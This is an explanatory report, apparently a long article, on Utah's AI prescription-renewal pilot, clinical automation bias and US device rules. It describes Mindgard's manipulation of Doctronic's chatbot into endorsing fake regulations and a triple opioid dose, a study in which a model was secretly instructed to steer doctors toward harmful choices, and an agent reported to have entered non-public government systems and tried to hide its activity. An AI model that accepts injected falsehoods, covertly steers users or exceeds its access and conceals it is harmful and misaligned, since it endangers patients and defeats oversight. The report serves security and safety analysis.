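In a pilot program, Utah has let an AI system made by the startup Doctronic renew prescriptions, not just give advice. In January 2026, just after the state announced the pilot, the security firm Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot to recommend triple the usual dose of an opioid. The company and the state replied that the renewal system could never have supplied it. They are probably right about the opioid, but their reply is less convincing for ordinary drugs and for the notes that Doctronic's AI passes to doctors.

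### What the agreement allows

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is titled a draft but was signed by the parties in October 2025. Utah normally requires a licensed clinician to authorise a renewal. Regulators agreed that for 12 months they would not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against doctors for letting the AI issue renewals under their names. Patients kept their right to sue.

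The chatbot is allowed to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a treatment. It can renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes injections and controlled substances.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and sends the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule doesn't match. Next, the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it approves the renewal, the pharmacist receives an order marked as coming from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

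Under the signed terms, doctors would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first phase longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase.

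Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing long-term medicines. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) adds that matching doctors in a structured evaluation does not show that a system can withstand attempts to deceive it.

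### Mindgard's findings and the replies

Mindgard found that the public chatbot accepted invented regulatory updates. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the chatbot stated that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended and that methamphetamine was an unrestricted treatment. It also gave the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual dose for most adults. Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard said such systems were some of the easiest targets of his career.

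The false content could also affect the medical summaries the chatbot writes. Doctronic offers patients a video visit with a doctor after they talk to the AI, so a doctor could receive an invented guideline or dose in what looks like an ordinary clinical note.

Mindgard told Doctronic's support team about the problem on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying it was resolved. The researchers replied on 27 January that the flaws remained and that they planned to publish. The support ticket closed again two days later.

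In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, said patients in the pilot were safe because Mindgard had tested a different system, and the firm's manipulation lasted for a single session and affected no other user. He also said that the renewal system checks doses against outside databases and that no conversation can change the code that limits it to listed drugs. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

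The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sided with the company in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It concluded that the safeguards made harm to "typical users" much less likely and that hard stops prevented the release of controlled substances. The point about hard stops is a good answer to Mindgard, but a security test is about people who deliberately behave unusually, so the point about typical users does not address it.

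### From manipulated text to a dispensed drug

The strength of each side's argument depends on the drug. The table shows how the renewal system, as the agreement describes it, would handle three requests if someone had already successfully manipulated the language model.

| Barrier | OxyContin at triple the dose | A listed drug at triple the dose | A listed drug at the usual dose that is no longer safe for the patient |
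|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed drug list | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Comparison with pharmacy records | Sends it to a doctor | Sends it to a doctor | No effect |
| The AI's medical questions | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Doctor's review before the order goes out (first phase only) | Could stop it | Could stop it | Could stop it if the AI's notes are accurate |
| Pharmacist | Could stop it | Could stop it | Could stop it, but has little information |

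Mindgard's most alarming example fails at the first barrier, whatever dose the model gives, because OxyContin is not on the list. A higher dose of a listed drug should fail at the second barrier, because the dispensing record comes from pharmacies and the patient cannot change it through the chat.

The last column is more worrying. Suppose a patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner on the list, and has started to bleed. The drug is permitted and the dose matches the record, so the renewal passes the fixed checks. Only the AI's questions or the people who read its output could stop it. This failure can happen without an attacker, since a patient may not mention the bleeding.

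Pavelle told MedCity News that the system takes medications from the patient's medical records, but the agreement requires only a check of dispensing records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office says dispensing records can omit information such as kidney tests, a recent pregnancy and a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. It also acknowledges that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

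Pavelle's argument about single sessions holds for other patients, but a patient who wants a drug needs to deceive the system only in their own session. Pavelle doubted there was much of a black market for statins, and most of the listed drugs are poor targets. But the original list also included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. The state has since removed it.

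The public chatbot has fewer safeguards than the Utah renewal programme. The agreement excludes every other service on Doctronic's website, so the list of 190 drugs and the three review phases do not apply to people who use the chatbot and then see a doctor by video. Pavelle told Axios that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled substances, whatever a generated note contains, and that a licensed doctor reviews every prescription nationwide. For other drugs, the doctor's review is the main safeguard, but the summary the doctor reads may contain the false information. The false claim about vaccines could cause harm even if nothing is prescribed.

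### Limits that do not depend on the model

The drug list works because ordinary software can enforce it without asking the language model. Let $x$ be anything a user types or uploads and $a(x)$ the renewal that the model then proposes. Let $L$ be all renewals of listed drugs, and $R$ all renewals that match the patient's pharmacy record. If separate code blocks everything outside these two sets, then for any renewal the system issues automatically:

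$$\max_x\ \text{harm}\big(a(x)\big)\ \leq\ \max_{a\,\in\,L\cap R}\ \text{harm}(a)$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x$, so a cleverer attack cannot raise the limit. Warnings in a prompt and training against injection do not guarantee such a limit. The guarantee holds only if the code takes the drug list and the pharmacy record from a source the conversation cannot change. It also covers only drugs issued wrongly, not wrongful refusals, which may leave patients without medicine they need.

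Some of Doctronic's other safeguards are weaker because they also rely on AI. A "guardian" system monitors conversations for risky behaviour, and the agreement provides for a language model to review every interaction. These may catch ordinary mistakes, but they process text written by an attacker, which could manipulate them too.

Under the formula, the limit on harm is high if the list includes a dangerous drug, however well the code works. In May 2026 the state's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and has since removed it. For apixaban and two similar drugs, the office proposed asking patients about bleeding and sending any positive answer to a doctor. It also proposed requiring current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a doctor. The laboratory requirement is the stronger protection against deception, because faking a result in a laboratory's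 records is harder than giving a false answer about bleeding.

All of this relies on Doctronic's description of its own software. The agreement often attributes checks to "Doctronic's AI" without specifying which run as separate code. Researchers could settle much of the dispute with a public test in which they try to get the renewal system itself to send a prescription for a forbidden drug or dose to a dummy pharmacy.

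### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and that at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal 97% of the time.

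For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| AI sent the case to a doctor, who agreed with that choice | 193 |
| AI sent the case to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | 87 |

The second doctor approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had questioned, so some of the disagreement reflects differences between doctors. The State of Utah reports in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. But in the second phase, all of the roughly 65 disputed renewals would reach a pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

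These results are encouraging for ordinary use, though the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient had misled the AI, a doctor could have agreed with a bad recommendation and the case would have counted as a success.

The number of reviewed cases is also too small to rule out rare harm. If 250 prescriptions in a drug group produced no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, since $0.988^{250}\approx0.05$. Random checks in the third phase would also be a poor defence against deliberate misuse. With 10% of renewals reviewed, if someone obtained ten by deception, there would be about a 35% chance that none would be reviewed ($0.9^{10}$), and any review would come after the pharmacy had received the order.

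About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most.

### Protests, fixes and new pilots

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began, and they argued that a clinician needs to reassess the patient for every renewal. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce answered that a doctor was already reviewing every renewal. That supports continuing the first phase but not moving to the second. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July doctors were still reviewing every order and the company expected to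 move to full automation soon.

Outside critics had some effect. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, objected in March that nobody planned an independent evaluation and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The state also found that the terms capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees, and it now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

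The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that Doctronic had held talks about expanding to several states, including Texas, Arizona and Missouri. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

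Utah has also approved other companies. Legion Health is allowed to renew some psychiatric drugs, and August AI plans to start with about 148 drugs for chronic conditions, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Since October, Nolla Health's AI has been able to write first prescriptions for acne, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports.

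Nolla's system issues first prescriptions, which can't be checked against an earlier one, so it lacks one of the barriers that protect Doctronic's patients. Its safety therefore depends more on its drug list. The list contains only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so even a completely fooled model could do fairly little damage. The same design would be much riskier with Doctronic's list.

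### AI agents with access to hospital records

Hospitals are starting to use AI agents that can do far more than renew prescriptions. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes agents with access to health records, billing and messaging systems. Security experts warn that an outsider could use prompt injection to take over such an agent, look up private information and move between systems. An agent with broad permissions could also change passwords or doctors' orders.

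In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 28% said their organisations already used AI agents and another 44% said theirs were testing them. Most (72%) said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from IT. The survey was done for Imprivata, a digital security company with a commercial interest in the problem, so the figures warrant some caution.

Agents can cause a breach without an attacker. In 2024, a note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia broke into non-public parts of a government network in the summer of 2026 and appeared to try to hide evidence of its activity.

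Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, proposes giving an agent permission to do one task for a limited time. This applies the principle behind Utah's drug list to a hospital's computers. An agent that can read one patient's record for ten minutes can leak only that record, even if an attacker controls it completely. In Ontario, limiting the agent's permission to a single meeting would have kept it out of later ones. Setting up and maintaining such limits takes work, and may be hardest for rural hospitals with small budgets and overworked staff.

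## Whether doctors notice wrong or manipulated AI advice

When Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the prescription pilot, the state replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. Much of clinical AI comes with similar reassurances. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises an argument that clinicians remain the last line of defence against the technology's mistakes, whether a central regulator or the hospital oversees it. But clinicians can protect patients from a model that does badly at a new hospital, or one that somebody has manipulated, only if they notice its bad advice.

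Christopher Myers, a business professor quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), calls noticing wrong AI advice an almost superhuman burden for doctors, because hospitals expect them to rely on AI to avoid errors and also hold them responsible for knowing when to overrule it.

### A chatbot with secret instructions

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expertise protects doctors from an adversarial AI model. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with strokes, head injuries and similar emergencies. They made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with an AI model's help.

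Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions and did not know that the instructions differed. One set told the model to steer the physician towards harmful options, and the other towards correct ones. Experts had agreed which options were harmful and which were correct. The table shows the results across 2,485 decision points that the instructions targeted.

| | Model told to help | Model told to harm |
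|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 (9%) | 190 (84%) |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Every physician worked under both conditions, so a difference in skill between groups cannot explain the result. Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians from making harmful decisions.

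Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and the other 49 reported something unusual. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

Some physicians were probably better than others at resisting the hostile model. Each physician faced about 11 targeted decisions, at least five of them with the hostile model if the decisions were split equally between the two conditions. If every physician had a 49% risk of choosing the harmful option at each of five independent decisions, about 3% would have avoided every harmful option ($0.51^5\approx0.03$), but 16% did. However, decisions within a case affect one another, which could also produce this pattern.

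### From a written case to the ward

The 49% does not estimate how often patients would come to harm, because the physicians worked from written cases, as Brian Hudes, a doctor, points out in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* On a ward, they could have examined the patient, asked a colleague or changed course when a treatment failed, and a pharmacist might have questioned the order. The physicians also had less reason to be careful, because no real patient could be harmed.

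Other differences could make a ward more dangerous. Doctors there have many patients and frequent interruptions, and they may have used a tool for months without trouble before someone tampers with it.

The comparison also makes the helpful model look better than it should, because its instructions pointed it to the correct options, an advantage no real chatbot has. The difference between the two conditions also does not show how the physicians would have done alone. The experiment is strong evidence for the narrower conclusion that expert knowledge does not reliably reveal when a chatbot is working against its user. This undermines the usual reassurance about manipulated models, at least where a doctor's judgement is the only check.

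### Advice that is wrong by accident

Most bad AI advice is unintentional. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states responded to a biased model. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, then three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with a biased model's.

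Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes biased models, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. This bias resembles the shortcuts that X-ray models learn by accident. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model. Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

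| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without heat maps, the loss of accuracy with the biased model came mainly from lower specificity. Adding heat maps recovered only about two points of accuracy, which could be due to chance. The researchers had expected more because they had made the model's faults obvious. In the pneumonia example, the heat map highlighted low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought clinicians would see that the model was using irrelevant areas and stop relying on it.

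Training doctors to question AI does not solve the problem either. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

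Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

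The tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence is called automation bias, and it can be much stronger than in these two experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Plain errors therefore did about as much damage among inexperienced radiologists as deliberate steering did in Barrit's experiment, although an attacker could choose the errors that hurt patients most.

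Doctors can defer to bad advice from people as well as from AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment in which inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a radiologist.

### Evidence from real patients

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models and doctors have used fixed written cases. However, some evidence from practice comes from machines that record the heart's electrical activity, which have long printed an automatic interpretation. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

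*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments, reports a more reassuring result. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so wholesale copying is unlikely. However, this result provides little evidence about how the doctors would have handled wrong advice.

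AI can also influence doctors who never see its output. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment covering over 10,000 visits to a Chinese public hospital, in which researchers offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. Of the patients offered the chatbot, 17% used it, and clinical decisions then shifted toward its advice. A doctor's review may therefore be less independent than it looks if the patient has already consulted the same kind of model.

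### When clinicians do better with AI

Several trials have found that doctors improve with AI, as Penda's clinical officers did in Nairobi. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands worked on standardised cases, and those with access to GPT-4o did significantly better than those without. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone.

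These gains are compatible with the harm in the other experiments because the advice in the successful trials was usually right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answers with citations and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

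In 171 of those decisions the physician was initially wrong and the AI right, and physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. In 48, the physician was right and the AI wrong, and physicians gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time. The net gain from these disagreements was:

$$0.643\times171-0.354\times48\approx110-17=93$$

Physicians also abandoned six right answers that the AI agreed with, leaving a net gain of 87 correct decisions. They were only moderately good at telling good advice from bad, and their accuracy improved because the AI corrected them far more often than it misled them. If the AI had been wrong every time and they had given up right answers at the same rate, their accuracy would have fallen from about 71% to 46% ($0.708\times0.646$). A trial with a good model therefore cannot show that physicians would be safe using a bad one.

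Citations did not reliably help physicians reject errors. When the AI was wrong, physicians abandoned 15 of 23 right answers if they thought a citation supported the AI's answer, and two of 25 if they did not. The numbers are small and the citations were not randomised, but the pattern is worrying for systems that answer from a document library, because someone could plant a document for the AI to cite in support of a wrong answer.

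In other experiments, clinicians resisted bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a test of an AI dermatology tool with nearly 800 people. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy stayed about the same. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases and a model whose advice on fluids and blood-pressure drugs was often poor. Following every recommendation would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, and physicians without advice did so in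 47.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

They often did this by slightly adjusting a poor recommendation, for example by changing the dose of one treatment. A few said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. But they chose the exact plan the model recommended more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%), and this shift was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. A fixed suggestion that differs only slightly from a better option is probably easier to resist than a chatbot that keeps arguing for a harmful option.

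### Deciding before seeing the advice

One proposed safeguard is for doctors to record their own opinion before they see the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders among 70 American physicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

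This is not evidence against the safeguard, because the AI scored 87% or more alone, and seeing good advice early should help. When the advice is wrong, seeing it first seems to hurt. In the dermatology experiment that Columbia DBMI describes, even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found the same benefit from deciding first, but among trainee teachers.

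Answering before seeing the AI's advice only partly protects doctors. In Chanda's study, the physicians all answered first and still gave up a third of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. Everett and colleagues also found signs that their AI's supposedly independent analysis drew on the opinion the doctor had pasted in, although it had been instructed not to do this. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the doctor's answer out of the prompt until the model has given its own.

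### A second model

A second model could be used to alert doctors to the first model's mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians who had AI training. They were given ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Some physicians saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from other families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). It had also seen ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, so the trial cannot separate the two effects.

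Hiding doubtful AI advice altogether can lead to undertreatment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians reviewed new cases of respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions cut the accuracy of their treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then missed more treatments that patients needed. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so a second model that had to find the errors without them would do worse.

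A second model also helps little if it reads the same false note as the first, as the teams of AI agents did. It is more likely to help when someone has changed only one chatbot's instructions, as in Barrit's experiment, though the traffic-light trial tested planted errors, not a chatbot that argues for them.

### Keeping a record of disagreements

The evidence for logging disagreements between doctors and AI is indirect. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw an AI's. The clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time when they accepted its recommendation and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it. Rejections were therefore a poor guide to the model's errors, so a log of disagreements is useful only if someone later establishes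 the correct diagnosis.

The log would also have missed some errors. Clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, and in 33 of those cases their first diagnosis had matched the AI's. A hospital that records only final decisions will miss even more, because a doctor who switched to a harmful choice on a chatbot's advice will appear to agree with the chatbot.

If doctors' first opinions are recorded, a hostile model might be easier to detect, because many doctors would change their minds towards the same bad option. Pooling doctors' complaints could also help, since 49 of the physicians whom Barrit's model misled had noticed something odd, though almost none identified the cause. Recording all this takes time, and staff who already deal with dozens of false sepsis alerts for each real case may not keep it up.

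## What American and European device rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review some decision support software, because a doctor or other professional is supposed to be able to judge its recommendations independently. Makers of other medical software generally have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective, or equivalent to a product already on sale. The agency recommends tests at several hospitals and some protection against attacks, but most of the details are not binding. European law has requirements that specifically cover data poisoning and adversarial examples, but they do not yet apply to medical devices.

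### Which software FDA reviews

Under American law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made an exception for some decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern of repeated measurements.
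- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The table applies these conditions to several kinds of software, most of them taken from FDA's own examples.

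| Software | Does FDA treat it as a device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that looks for disease in an X-ray, skin photograph or tissue slide | Yes | It analyses a medical image |
| Sepsis alert | Yes | It gives a specific, urgent diagnosis |
| Treatment advice for patients | Yes | The user is not a professional |
| Prediction of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | Yes | The decision is urgent |
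| Prediction of heart disease in the longer term | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | A doctor has time to consider it |
| List of asthma drugs suited to a patient's record | No, if the doctor can review the basis | It meets all four conditions |

Small differences in the data can also determine whether software is a device. Software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because those readings are a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result is medical information. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some products that are legally devices, including some meant for patients.

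FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) thought it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment on changes that were more than minor. FDA's commissioner had presented the changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental shift, since FDA had kept many of its existing policies.

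Under the current version, FDA does not intend to act against software that offers a doctor only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Because the doctor sees no alternatives to compare it with, being able to review the reasons for it matters more.

For that review, FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, which patients the data came from and how results varied between groups. In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites but does not tell doctors how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups or levels of breast density. FDA would treat the program as a device, partly because doctors could not tell whether the results apply to their own patients.

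Such disclosure helps a doctor who notices that the data came from very different patients, but it would not reveal poisoned training data or a shortcut the maker had missed. FDA cites automation bias as a reason to keep software for urgent decisions under review, since people in a hurry have less time to consider other information. But in the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI even though they had about 12 minutes per case. The exemption therefore relies on doctors more than the experiments justify.

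### Testing at other hospitals

The most detailed American document on testing is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued as a draft in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when FDA made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). FDA had earlier listed it as a second-tier priority. Even a final version would not bind makers, because "should" in FDA guidance means recommended but not required. Reviewers can still ask for more evidence before they allow a product onto the market.

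FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that makers keep the test data hidden from the people building the model. It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that makers who rely on foreign data explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States.

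The draft also covers several of the faults researchers found in X-ray and eye-screening models. FDA warns that a model can learn to recognise a scanner or a hospital, for example when all the diseased patients were imaged on the same machine, and that this fault is particularly hard to find if the test data contain the same clue, as happened with the COVID-19 detectors. Under the draft, makers should report results separately by age, sex, race, clinical site and equipment, including the brand of camera. These groups need to be large enough for firm statistical conclusions only if the maker claims that the device works in a particular group.

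FDA recommends that makers of software with adjustable alert thresholds explain who can change the thresholds, whether a setting applies to a patient, a site or a whole hospital network, and how the software performs at the available settings. A hospital could use this information as a starting point for its own tests.

Three sites are much better than one, but they can easily miss a problem. Suppose a model fails at a share $f$ of hospitals and the maker picks $n$ test sites at random. The chance that none of them reveals the failure is:

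$$(1-f)^n$$

If the model fails at one hospital in five, three randomly chosen test sites would include none of those hospitals 51% of the time ($0.8^3$), and ten sites would include none 11% of the time. Real test sites are not a random sample, because a maker needs hospitals with good records and staff to run the study. FDA therefore suggests mixing settings, such as large academic hospitals and community hospitals.

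After a device goes on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Monitoring for a gradual loss of accuracy is mostly voluntary. FDA suggests a plan for tracking changes in patients, disease rates, input data and users' behaviour. It generally does not require one for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency can require a plan for a new type of device, or as a condition of premarket approval.

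### Security duties and attack tests

Cybersecurity is the one area where makers have a specific statutory duty. Congress added section 524B to the federal device law in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Under the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a maker applying to sell such a device must submit a plan to find and fix weaknesses after the sale, have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and supply updates and patches.

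The duty applies only to makers who submit a device for review, so it does not cover decision support that can be sold without review. The FDA can also exempt types of device from the duty.

A duty to supply patches works well for ordinary software flaws, such as a weak login. A model's sensitivity to faint noise is harder to patch, because retraining may reduce accuracy on unaltered scans.

In its draft on AI devices, FDA connects these general duties to attacks on models. It lists data poisoning and model evasion, its term for attacks with adversarial examples. It also warns that an attacker could steal a model, extract private data, strengthen a bias or slowly shift the input data until performance declines. The list does not include prompt injection, but FDA notes that it is incomplete.

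The agency suggests guarding against poisoning by checking where data came from, looking for anomalies and using cryptographic hashes to detect changes. It suggests adversarial training and strict input checks to guard against evasion, and asks makers to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy.

FDA also wants makers to explain how their security tests address the model's risks. At a minimum, it recommends fuzz testing, which feeds malformed data to the software, and penetration testing, where testers try to break in. A maker could do both without computing an adversarial example, because adversarial examples are well-formed images that would pass a test for corrupted files. The draft sets no maximum attack success rate. A reviewer could ask for an adversarial test, but a hospital cannot assume that a device on the market has passed one.

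*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is FDA's current general guidance. The agency reissued it in February to match new quality-management rules (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*). Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to an industry document, AAMI CR515:2025, for more detail on threat models for machine-learning devices.

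### Updates and generative AI

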